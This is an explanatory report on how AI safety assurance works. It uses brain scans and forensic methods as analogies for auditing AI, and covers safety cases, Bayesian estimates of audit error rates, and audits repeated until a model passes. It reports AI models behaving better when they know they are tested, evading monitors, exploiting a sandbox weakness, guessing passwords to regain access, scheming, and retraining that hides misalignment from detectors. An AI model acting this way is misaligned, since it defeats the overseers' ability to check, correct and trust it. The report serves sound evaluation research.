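# Judging AI systems or judging the tools and research used to assess them

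## Three things a safety judgement can be about

AI safety assurance means finding out whether an artificial intelligence system is safe enough to use, and giving other people good grounds to believe the answer. Companies that build large AI models do part of this work before they release a model, and government institutes, outside auditors and academic researchers do other parts. Much of the work starts with a question that CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, phrases as "How safe is a given AI model?" Evaluators can rarely answer that directly. They can't stage a biological attack to learn whether a chatbot would help with one, so they measure something related, such as whether the chatbot gives accurate laboratory advice or whether volunteers draw up a plan faster with access to it. CSET calls such measures proxies, and somebody then has to judge how much evaluators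 can learn from a proxy about the danger itself.

A safety judgement can be about a system (this model, in this deployment, will not do X), a tool (this test catches models that do X, at a known rate) or a research claim (models trained in this way do not come to do X). People easily confuse these. "The model passed its safety evaluation" sounds like a remark about the model, but its value as evidence depends almost entirely on the quality of the evaluation.

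In this report, a *system* means a specified version of an AI model, together with the software around it, its permissions and the setting in which it runs. The setting matters because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with access to a company's servers. A *tool* is any method for assessing a system, such as a list of test questions, an investigation by a team of auditors, or a technique for reading the model's internal computations. *Certification* is a formal verdict that a particular system meets stated requirements. It may rest on a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Validation* means showing with evidence that a tool measures or detects what it is supposed to, and how often it errs.

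### A patient's scan

Suppose a 70-year-old woman has begun to forget things, and her doctor orders a brain scan that can show amyloid plaques, protein deposits that are a hallmark of Alzheimer's disease. The scan comes back normal. "She has no significant plaque" is a judgement about her, and it is the one she cares about. How much she should trust it depends on how often the scan misses plaque, which she can't learn from her own scan. She needs studies of other people who had the same scan and whose brains were then examined by other means.

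*Post-mortem histopathology underlying β-amyloid PET imaging following flutemetamol F 18 injection* (Ikonomovic, Buckley and colleagues, 2016) compares readings of patients' brain scans with the plaques found in their brains after death. The patients came from dementia clinics and hospices and had a year or less to live when they joined. Five readers, who first had to classify at least 14 of 15 practice cases correctly, judged each scan without other information about the patient, and the majority judgement was used. After the patients died, two pathologists who had not seen the scans graded the density of plaques at 240 places in the cortex of each brain. Both results were available for 106 people.

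The microscope supplied the *ground truth*: knowledge, independent of the tool, of whether the fault is present. By that standard 76 brains had significant plaque, and the scan readers had flagged 69 of them. This share, about 91%, is the *sensitivity* of the scan. The other 30 brains did not have significant plaque, and the readers had flagged 3 of those anyway, a *false-positive rate* of 10%. The *base rate* is the share of people in the relevant population who have the condition before anyone tests them. Among these patients it was 72%. Among healthy fifty-year-olds it would be far lower, and a larger share of the positive scans would be false alarms even if the scanner worked exactly as well. (Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the base rate with the two error rates.)

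So the woman's diagnosis depends on the scan's error rates, which come from research on patients whose condition was established in another way. If that research is poor, her diagnosis is unreliable even if her scan image is sharp.

The same example can include a broader research claim. Suppose a company announces that people who take its new drug do not develop plaque. The claim covers everyone who takes the drug, including people who have not started yet, and if it is true, a doctor might one day skip the scan. But the company would probably have used the scan to measure plaque in its trial, and if the scan misses plaque, the drug looks more effective than it is. Research can also support the scan. Doctors have some reason to trust it before any autopsy, because chemists derived its tracer from dyes that stain plaque in tissue samples.

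### The same example with an AI model

In the AI version of this example, a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software largely on its own, takes the patient's place. A bank wants to use the agent but worries that it might occasionally plant a hidden flaw that an outsider could exploit later. An audit team probes the agent for two weeks and finds nothing.

The judgement about the system is that "this agent, in this version and with these permissions, will not sabotage the bank's code." It depends on a judgement about the audit's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Here, sensitivity is the share of models with a habit of planting flaws that the team would catch, and the false-positive rate is the share of models without the habit that it would wrongly accuse. Both have to be measured on models already known to have the habit or not. The company that built the agent may also make the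 equivalent of the drug claim, that models trained by its recipe do not end up sabotaging code. To support this, it would train a number of models by the recipe and audit them, quite possibly with the same audit.

AI has no equivalent of the autopsy. Engineers can copy every number inside a model, but nobody can yet tell from those numbers whether the model would sabotage a bank's code. Researchers work around this by deliberately training a model to have a particular fault, then testing whether auditors who don't know what the fault is can find it. Such a model is called a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. It provides ground truth, but only about a fault that somebody chose to put there.

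The base rate is even harder to establish. Doctors can estimate how common plaque is at seventy, but no one knows how many commercial models have a hidden tendency to sabotage, since that is what the audits are meant to find out.

### A sound method and a sound use of it

A forensic method that works in studies can still fail in a particular case. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by a council of scientists who advised the US president, separates *foundational validity*, which is evidence that a method works in general, with known error rates, from *validity as applied*, which is evidence that it worked in the case at hand. The report matches each to a requirement in the US rules on expert testimony.

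DNA matching has the general kind of validity. For samples from one person, or simple mixtures from two, researchers have measured the accuracy of every step of the method, and the chance that two people match by coincidence is tiny. But if a technician swaps two tubes, the wrong person can still match. PCAST thinks such human and technical failures may be hundreds of times more common than coincidental matches, so the chance of coincidence is the wrong figure for a lawyer to quote alone.

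Bitemark comparison is the opposite case, an unreliable method that can still give a correct answer. In the few studies that exist, examiners wrongly matched a bite to a suspect more than ten percent of the time, sometimes far more, and they could not consistently agree on which injuries were human bites. An examiner might still follow the protocol carefully and identify the right person, and a confession might later support the finding. That success would not be evidence that the method will work in the next case. PCAST states plainly that experience, certification programmes and codes of ethics cannot substitute for measured error rates.

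A general error rate may not fit a particular case, even when no one has made a mistake. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, calls it well established that a test's sensitivity varies with the patients and the setting. For example, according to *Breast cancer survivors' risk of interval cancers and false positive results*, first-round mammography screening caught 80.8% of cancers in women who had never had breast cancer before and 51.6% in women who had. A doctor who quotes the first figure to a survivor gives her a false picture of her own risk.

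An AI audit can go wrong in all of these ways. The team may have an excellent record on model organisms but receive last month's version of the bank's agent, or get two days for a job that took two weeks in the validation study. The agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. Or the planted faults in the validation study may have been too easy to find. Ikonomovic and colleagues warn of a similar problem in medicine, where a study that compares only advanced dementia patients with healthy people will make almost any scan look good, even though the people who stand to benefit from the scan are the borderline cases. Their own study did include borderline brains, and most of its errors were close to the line. Conversely, an auditor may use a technique that nobody has checked and still find a real fault. The bank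 should fix the fault, but it should not take much comfort if the same technique finds nothing next time.

### What validates the validator

The autopsy used to validate the scan can itself be questioned. The pathologists in the plaque study averaged many readings for each brain, but the case table also lists a conventional grade from a second pair of pathologists. The two gradings disagree on whether the brain had significant plaque in 15 of the 106 cases. A long delay between scan and autopsy also makes the comparison less certain. One patient with a normal scan and significant plaque at autopsy had died 611 days after the scan, and Ikonomovic and colleagues could not say whether the plaque had grown in between.

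In *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025) conclude more generally that most studies cannot observe a patient's true state, so researchers use a reference standard, the best other test they have. The reference standard is itself a tool, so strictly speaking the study shows how well two tests agree, and readers have to assume that the reference standard is right.

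In AI safety, each assessment can itself need assessing. An automated grader marks a model's answers, people check a sample of those marks using a written rubric, and someone could fairly ask for evidence about the rubric. The same is true of research papers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes standards for judging work in the field and tries its rubric out on eight influential papers. It acknowledges that the agreement it measured between raters is only an internal check, and that the rubric still needs outside coders. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), which sets out a framework for evaluating AI decisions, treats every evaluator, human or automated, as fallible and its output as a noisy measurement. This doesn't end the chain of assessments, because every result still depends on the measurements being good enough.

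Counting the mistakes that turn up in daily use can understate the error rate, because most mistakes go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that its error rate was one in 11 million, because the bureau had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and only one was known to be wrong. As PCAST points out, he had assumed that every mistake comes to light. In medicine, *How does age affect baseline screening mammography performance measures?* put the share of US mammography facilities able to track the cancers they had missed at under 5% in 2008. Similarly, if an AI agent works at a bank for a year and nobody discovers sabotage, that doesn't show there was none, because well-hidden sabotage would also go undiscovered.

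Comparing several imperfect tools works better. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the thermometer. Differences between readings led makers to use more reliable liquids, and calibration taught people more about what temperature is, even though nobody could look up the true temperature first. When two tools disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but two tools can also agree and both be wrong because they share a weakness. For example, two audits that both rely on what a model says about itself will agree about a model that has learned to say the right things, and both will be wrong. Measuring how often a tool errs requires knowing the right answer in enough cases, which agreement alone can't provide, so the regress can stop only where ground truth is available.

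Some judgements about AI models can be checked directly against the facts. Any competent person can check whether a model planted a flaw in a particular file during a particular test, and researchers who trained a fault into a model know that they did. But no one can directly check what a commercial model would do next year in a situation that no one has staged, so the chain of checks behind that judgement doesn't end in a known fact.

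### Certify, validate or establish the method

People who accept all of this still disagree about what safety assurance should aim at. Some would certify particular systems, because those are what cause harm and what people have to make decisions about. The bank has to approve or reject this agent this spring, with whatever evidence it has. Refusing to judge until the tools are perfect is also a decision, and somebody bears the consequences. But any unknown errors in the tools carry over into the verdict, which may also lapse when the company releases the next version.

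Others would validate the tools first. They argue that a clean result from an audit with unknown error rates is close to meaningless, and that a validated audit can be reused on many systems. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of AI safety benchmarks, argues that auditing tools need benchmarks too, because the quality of audits is "often presumed rather than tested". Weidinger and colleagues find that case-by-case checks rarely scale, and want evaluation to become a mature science, with tools that give consistent results that hold in real use. However, models change quickly, and a tool that worked on last year's models may need to be validated again while companies keep releasing new ones.

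The third thing a safety judgement can be about is the method used to build a system. Tests only sample a system's behaviour, and nobody can test a system that does not exist yet. If researchers understood why a training method produces models that do not sabotage code, they could place some trust in the next model trained the same way before auditing it. But they would need tools to find out whether the method works, and it would have to work for models more capable than any they had studied.

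## Certifying a particular AI system

A bank that has test results for a coding agent needs a way to decide from them whether to approve it. Engineers who build nuclear plants, aircraft and cars use safety cases for this, and AI companies have begun to borrow the idea. Each safety case covers a particular system in a particular use. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and by 2014 three-quarters of UK military aircraft had one written in the same diagram notation.

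### The parts of a safety case

The case starts with a top-level claim about what the system will not do. It then describes the deployment, lists the hazards (potential sources of harm), and argues that each one is under control, with evidence for each step. It should also state when it stops applying.

The following short case for the bank's agent uses invented figures. A dagger (†) marks each step that holds only if someone's tools or safeguards work as well as they are supposed to.

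1. Top claim: version 4.2 of the agent will not cause a serious loss by putting an exploitable flaw into the bank's payment software.
2. Deployment: for twelve months the agent writes changes to that software. It cannot reach the internet or the live payment system,† and an engineer approves every change.
3. Hazards: the agent plants a flaw on purpose, makes an innocent mistake with the same effect, or obeys instructions that an outsider has hidden in a file.†
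4. Argument about the first hazard: the agent has no habit of planting flaws,† and if it had one, the engineers would catch nearly all of them.†
5. Evidence: auditors looked for the habit for two weeks and found nothing.† In a trial, the engineers caught 46 of 50 flaws that their colleagues had planted.†
6. Lapse: the case ends after a year, or sooner if the vendor changes the model, the bank widens its permissions, or monitoring software reports a suspicious change.†

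The top claim has no dagger of its own, but it inherits all the others.

In step 2, "cannot reach the internet" is a claim about a barrier that somebody has to test. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes a document about its tests, called a system card, when it releases a model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a case where such a barrier failed. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

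The list of hazards depends on the people and methods that produced it, and if they overlook one, the rest of the case will look just as complete. It also depends on what counts as harm. Feakins and colleagues criticise an influential AI safety case framework for considering only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches that level, and who decides. The bank could lose a great deal of money without the loss appearing in such a case.

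Step 4 is easy to skip. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI safety case that goes straight from the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack to the evidence, with no argument in between. It lacks a sentence like "a model that could mount such an attack would have scored higher on this test." That sentence makes explicit how the case depends on the tool, and an author who leaves it out never has to defend it. For the bank, the sentence would be "an agent with this habit would probably not have passed our audit," which two weeks of finding nothing can't establish.

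The result of 46 out of 50 is better evidence, because the engineers' colleagues knew where the flaws were. But people planted those flaws, and an agent's flaws might be harder to spot.

Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates gives the right combined risk only if the failures are unrelated, and they probably aren't. An agent that conceals things well enough to fool the auditors is likely to be good at hiding flaws too. Suppose the audit misses 20% of agents that have the habit, and the engineers miss 8% of flaws. If the failures were unrelated, the chance that an agent with the habit passes the audit and then gets a given flaw past the engineers would be 20% of 8%, or 1.6%. If the engineers catch only half of the flaws written by agents that fool the auditors, the chance is 10%.

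Developers sometimes write these assumptions down. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 is that the model cannot undermine the company's alignment assessment, the set of tests for unintended behaviour. This claim concerns whether the tests would still work if the model tried to interfere with them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a longer argument about misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. Another is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so Anthropic treats the completeness of its hazard list as a claim that needs support. A third is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere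 and that the company doesn't know about. Only one of the four claims supporting this is about the alignment assessment of the models in question. The others draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, and the way the company trained these models. The verdict on these particular systems therefore relies partly on research into how such systems come to behave as they do.

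### Why judge systems one at a time

Newer models from the same company are not always better behaved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, rated the model's misalignment risk as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. Mythos 5.1 came out in September and did slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 5, which was more than five weeks older. Mythos 5.1 was more likely to accept claims of authorisation that users couldn't prove, though it ignored explicit constraints less often than previous models. Two banks could reasonably rank Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 differently if one cared mostly about false claims of authorisation and the other about ignored constraints.

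Two AI systems can use identical models and still need separate verdicts. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have exactly the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and relaxes some of these in Mythos for people and organisations it has vetted. Smaller differences in setting can also matter. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own chat site, where it receives written safety instructions, than through the programming interface without them.

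Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, turn this into a rule for outside bodies that check AI systems. A finding should apply to "a defined AI-enabled service or decision process", not to a developer, model family or brand in general. The verifier has to review and reassess any new version the developer deploys and any significant change to the surrounding software. The finding also does not automatically carry over to another workflow, customer base, country or consequential use. For example, a company might use one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an outside check.

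They want the verification record to be specific enough to enforce this. For the bank, it would list version 4.2 and the software connected to it, the permitted and excluded uses, the data and outside tools that affect its work, the engineers who make the final decisions, and the controls that the verifier examined. It would also list what the verifier did not examine and how that limits the conclusion. This last item may be the most useful to the bank. If the verifier did not test whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in files, for example, the bank would know to spend its own money on that test.

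The obvious problem with certifying each system is the amount of work. Between 28 May and 22 September 2026 Anthropic published at least five system cards, and each model may run in thousands of settings. Kalkar and colleagues would require outside verification only in some settings, based on criteria set by lawmakers, such as how severe and reversible the harm could be, how sensitive the data is and how much the system does on its own. Sometimes a developer's internal testing would be enough.

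The word "automatically" also matters, because under the rule old evidence can still support a new verdict if somebody argues that it carries over. Anthropic has to do this even within a single release. It tested an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 for the ability to speed up AI research, and judged that snapshot to be representative of the final model. That is sensible, and the judgement may well be right, but it is an extra step in the argument that could be wrong. A strict ban on reusing evidence would be unworkable when models are released this often, so the rule is best read as putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to reuse it.

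### Very low, then low

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. The company rated the risk of significant harm from its models' misaligned actions as "very low", though higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier, highly capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 contains several kinds of evidence for this rating.

Anthropic staff saw nothing more worrying during Opus 5's training than they had with earlier models. In the alignment assessment, Opus 5 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on most measures. Two further evaluations, SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena, test whether a model can do something it shouldn't without a monitor noticing. Opus 5 evaded the monitor more often than some recent models, but less often than Mythos Preview. It also showed signs of knowing when it was being tested, at a rate Anthropic called elevated. To counter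 this, the company mainly used real working environments and its own code in the audits. It thought the model's awareness was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions.

Anthropic also monitored its own employees' use of the model. Its software found no malicious acts and no deliberate underperformance on tests, but caught occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions. When an intermediate version accidentally lost its login to a service, it tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, not pursuing a goal of its own. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model), but a company that runs a million completions a day could still see almost a hundred of them daily. The figure also excludes any cases the monitoring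 missed.

Anthropic reaches its verdict on Opus 5 mostly by comparing it with earlier models. It argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, does not appear to have more concerning alignment properties, and therefore adds no risk beyond what the company had described for Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) made a similar comparison in May, concluding that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Mythos Preview's capabilities and that catastrophic risks remained low.

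Comparing models saves a lot of work, and it is reasonable if both have been measured well. But if the behavioural tests miss the same fault in both models, the comparison will show no difference. The conditions of use also have to match. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi accepts that a model about as capable as Mythos 5 should get the same answer on thresholds that Mythos 5 did not cross, but only if someone has confirmed that halving the price and somewhat increasing the speed doesn't change that answer. A cheaper model may be used for more work in more places, which would give a rare fault more chances to cause damage.

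Some of the comparisons also rest on few runs. In a part of the assessment on biological weapons, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still judged it the weaker model in this field, partly because of a 24-hour exercise in protein design. Mythos 5 had one run and delivered all 30 designs. An early snapshot of Opus 5 had two runs, and delivered 17 unranked designs in one and none in the other. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not done these experiments at scale. Three runs can reveal a weakness worth investigating, but they are too few to give a good estimate of how often it occurs.

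When an AI system is judged by comparison with a baseline, any change to the baseline also affects the verdict. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In its August Risk Report, the company raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", attributing the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A Risk Report covers all of the company's models, so the new rating presumably also applied to Opus 5, which had been rated "very low" a few weeks earlier.

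Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the risk "remains" low, as set out in August. Much of the new evidence about the model itself was favourable. It had the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which grades a model's behaviour in simulated situations. There were roughly 2,000 of these, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or to overstep its boundaries. The company had also extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents, though it noted that the testing still has limits. But when Anthropic tested the model as an agent without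 the extra safeguards it uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

The model with the better audit score has the worse risk rating. These are compatible because the score summarises what the model did in the audit, while the rating also reflects how much Anthropic thinks it might be missing. But someone who compared only the risk ratings might conclude that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous, which Anthropic's evidence doesn't show.

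Outside testing adds less support for the low misalignment rating than it might seem to. Anthropic's announcement names METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as one of the external testers of Opus 5.5. METR (2026) looked at whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, using five tasks and ten business days of access. METR states that its summary does not attempt to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. The work is useful evidence about the model's effect on AI research at Anthropic, but using it to support the misalignment rating applies the finding outside its scope.

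Anthropic released both models, so neither rating kept a model off the market. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, by contrast, had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

A decision to hold a model back can rest on weaker tests than a decision to approve it, because even an unproven test can find a real fault. People still need to judge whether the fault would also occur in real use, since a false alarm can make a company lose a product. This is an argument for judging individual systems even with immature tools.

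### Can anyone certify a system as safe?

In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced models, said its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. This is hard to dispute if a certificate just means that a model passed its tests, since tests cover only a sample of a model's behavior.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that tests are only part of the argument. The bank also restricts what its agent can access and has engineers review its work. They can also reply that a safety case doesn't have to show that nothing will go wrong. A nuclear plant always has some risk of a radiological spill, and the people responsible have to decide how much risk they will tolerate after taking precautions. Under British safety regulation, they must make this risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they can stop when further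 precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

This works well enough for a bank that can put a figure on its losses, but it is less helpful if the worst outcome is the end of humanity. Feakins and colleagues point out that even a negligible chance of that would seem to make the severity in the calculation infinite, and they suggest using the same British principle to deal with the problem. But the principle is mainly a test of when to stop adding precautions. If nobody can estimate the remaining risk, a developer could take every practicable precaution and still not know whether the result is safe enough.

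The institute still studies how to argue that a particular system is safe. It made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since published templates and sketches for them. One covers an "inability" argument, that a model isn't capable of a given kind of cyberattack. Another covers a "control" argument, that safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it. Both give developers a structure for their evidence without judging any model.

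An inability argument holds only until the model acquires the ability. Anthropic used to rule out dangerous AI research skills with a set of automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not do the harder work either. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer counts the set as evidence that its models fall short. Its main reason for placing Opus 5 below the capability threshold is now that its own staff have worked with the model extensively and don't think it is close to replacing them. thezvi complains that the company is "going on vibes". Daily use by experts is better evidence than that phrase suggests, since it covers far more varied work than a fixed set of tasks, but no one has measured how often such impressions are wrong. A control argument can still hold once the model has the ability, but it depends on how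 well the safeguards and monitors work against a model that is trying to evade them.

### Hazards over a system's whole life

Feakins and colleagues have a different objection to AI safety cases. They think the idea is good but AI researchers have borrowed it badly. Much of the AI literature concentrates on the decision to deploy a finished model, and the argument for safety is that the developer looked for problems and didn't find any. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. Aircraft makers also run tests, for example to see what happens when birds hit an engine, but test flights without a crash are only part of the case that the aircraft is safe.

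In established safety engineering, engineers start a safety case when they start developing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. They first try to eliminate each hazard. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, record what they did, and name someone who accepts the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues apply this process to a model that might help with chemical or biological weapons. The hazard comes partly from the training data, which is too large to clean completely. Developers can train the model on human feedback to discourage harmful answers, but this works imperfectly, so they also train it to reason about safety rules. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk, including new problems that the feedback training caused, such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

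A safety case written only at the end can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that exists to approve a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to gather evidence about risks throughout development. They are less keen on the proposal that a second team write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, a method the UK Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected.

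The criticism is partly out of date. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic makes claims about how it trained its models, describes a review that takes place before it uses them internally, and includes a long appendix on monitoring. Feakins and colleagues also accept that some AI researchers discuss the earlier stages, though in too little detail. They are still right that the order matters, because a developer that discovers a hazard only in the final assessment has fewer ways to deal with it and stronger commercial reasons to call the remaining risk acceptable.

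The bank also controls only the later part of the agent's life. It can restrict permissions and review changes, but the vendor chose the training data and methods. Kalkar and colleagues note that companies that adopt AI rarely have access to the developer information they would need to evaluate a system in its setting. The bank and the vendor would therefore both have to contribute to a whole-life safety case for the agent, and the vendor would have to share records that it may prefer to keep private.

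Moving the argument earlier, to risk reduction during development, still leaves it dependent on tools. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a training method that OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research reported had cut scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. Those percentages come from tests, so if the method also made models better at recognising tests, the measured rate could fall further than the real one.

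Aircraft engineers also know a great deal about how a choice of material or wing shape affects the chance of failure, so a record of good design decisions is in itself strong evidence that an aircraft is safe. AI developers can record their training decisions just as carefully, but they can't yet predict from such a record whether a model will plant a flaw in a bank's code, so they have to test the model.

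## What a passed test is worth, given the test's error rates

The bank's auditors looked for two weeks and found nothing. To turn that result into a probability that the agent is sound, the bank needs the base rate of the fault, the audit's sensitivity and its false-positive rate. Nobody has good values of these for commercial agents, so the figures in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

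Suppose 10% of agents like this one have a habit of planting flaws, and the audit catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 agents, 100 have the habit, and the audit catches 80 of them and passes 20. Of the 900 without it, the audit flags 45 and passes 855. So 875 agents pass, and 20 of those, about 2.3%, have the habit. A pass therefore lowers the probability that the bank's agent has the habit from 10% to about 2.3%, which is useful but falls well short of ruling it out.

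Bayes' rule gives the same result for any inputs. With *b* for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate:

P(fault | pass) = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The risk after a pass depends mostly on the miss rate, 1 − s. If the audit catches only half of the faulty agents, 50 of them pass instead of 20, and the risk rises from 2.3% to about 5.5%. Raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 20% increases the risk only from 2.3% to 2.7%. The false-positive rate matters much more when the audit flags an agent, because 64% of flagged agents have the habit at a 5% rate, but only 31% do at a 20% rate. A vendor who tells the bank that its audit rarely flags sound models has therefore told it almost nothing about the risk after a pass.

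The chance that an agent has the fault despite passing depends as much on the base rate as on the test's sensitivity. This table gives that chance for a test with a 5% false-positive rate.

| Sensitivity | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 34% |
| 5% | 1% | 10% | 50% |

Two people can agree completely about the audit and still disagree about whether to deploy the agent, because one thinks hidden sabotage is rare and the other thinks it is common. (In polygraph screening a low base rate causes trouble on the other side, since most of the employees who fail may be innocent.)

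### When nobody knows the sensitivity

In the bottom row of the table, the audit flags faulty agents as often as sound ones, so a pass leaves the probability of the fault at 10%. A bank that knows nothing about the audit's sensitivity can't rule out this case, or the possibility that a pass makes the fault more likely. If every agent with the habit recognises the audit and behaves perfectly, while sound agents occasionally set off a false alarm, a pass raises the probability slightly, from 10% to 10.5%.

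People usually know something about an audit's sensitivity. If the bank thinks that sensitivities of 80% and 50% are equally likely, it can put the average, 65%, into the formula and get 3.9%. The calculation is valid, but its accuracy depends on the guess, and a vendor and a regulator may guess very differently until someone tries the audit on agents known to be faulty.

### How many trials a reliability claim needs

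A tool that has never missed a fault in trials may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. Statisticians usually quote a 95% upper bound, which is the value of *m* at which that chance drops to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a rough answer, divide 3 by the number of trials.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set of 56 models, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours. Suppose a hypothetical tool finds the hidden behaviour in all 56. The 95% upper bound on its miss rate is then about 5.2%, because a tool with a higher miss rate would miss at least one of the 56 more than 95% of the time.

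But this treats the 56 models as independent trials, and they may not be. A tool that has exposed one model's secret loyalty to a country will probably expose the next model with the same loyalty. If results for the same behaviour always go together, there are effectively only 14 trials, and the bound rises to about 19%. With the 10% base rate from before, a bank that takes the bound as the miss rate would put the risk after a pass at 0.6% for 56 trials and 2.2% for 14.

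Bounding the miss rate at 1% takes 299 trials without a miss, and bounding it at 0.1% takes almost 3,000. A single miss among the 56 trials would raise the bound from 5.2% to 8.2%. The bank's own engineers caught 46 of 50 planted flaws, a miss rate of 8%, but their true miss rate could be as high as 17%. These figures apply only to faults like the ones in the trials. Testing another 243 models with the same 14 behaviours would bring the total to 299, but it would reveal little about how often the test would miss a fifteenth behaviour.

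### Trying again until it passes

Suppose the audit flags the agent, so the vendor retrains it and resubmits it. If the retraining leaves the habit in place, and each audit independently misses it 20% of the time, the agent has about a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵).

A bank that hears only about the pass will be misled. Nearly all sound agents also pass within five attempts, so of 1,000 agents, about 67 faulty and 900 sound ones pass. The risk that a passing agent is faulty is then about 7%, three times what the bank would estimate if it assumed a single audit. If the bank learned that this agent had failed four times before passing, it should be almost certain that the agent is faulty, assuming the retraining changed nothing relevant. Retraining will sometimes work, so this is a worst case, but the bank can't tell how far the real risk is from it without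 seeing the failures.

Retrying does no such damage if each attempt is a genuinely new model. The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes developers with a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned model, and a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. The developers discard any model that fails and train a new one using another idea from the list. The first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, however many failed before it, because each attempt is a new draw from the same list.

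A commenter objects that the ideas' chances of working are probably linked, because either alignment is fairly easy and many of them work, or it is hard and almost none do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do, so the average is still 10%. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. But if the first nine models fail and the tenth passes, the tenth has only about a 21% chance, because nine failures suggest that none of the ideas work. So the bank would want to know the number of attempts in this case too.

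The post gives much worse odds if the test is used in training, with the model penalised whenever it fails. Its guess is that the chance of alignment then falls back to the base rate of 10%, because training turns detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. Its analogy is someone who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker and picks whoever can translate a particular sentence. This works if strangers don't know the sentence in advance, but if it is announced on a poster, the first person to walk past will look up the translation.

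This is an intuition about training, not a theorem, as the post acknowledges. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects the sharp division between measures for training and for checking, since ordinary training objectives already include many correlates of alignment. But it agrees that what developers leave out of training affects how well they can measure alignment afterwards. In practice, a vendor may read the audit report and adjust the training data. This falls between a fresh draw and direct training on the test, so the error rates from the tool's original trials no longer clearly apply to the retrained model.

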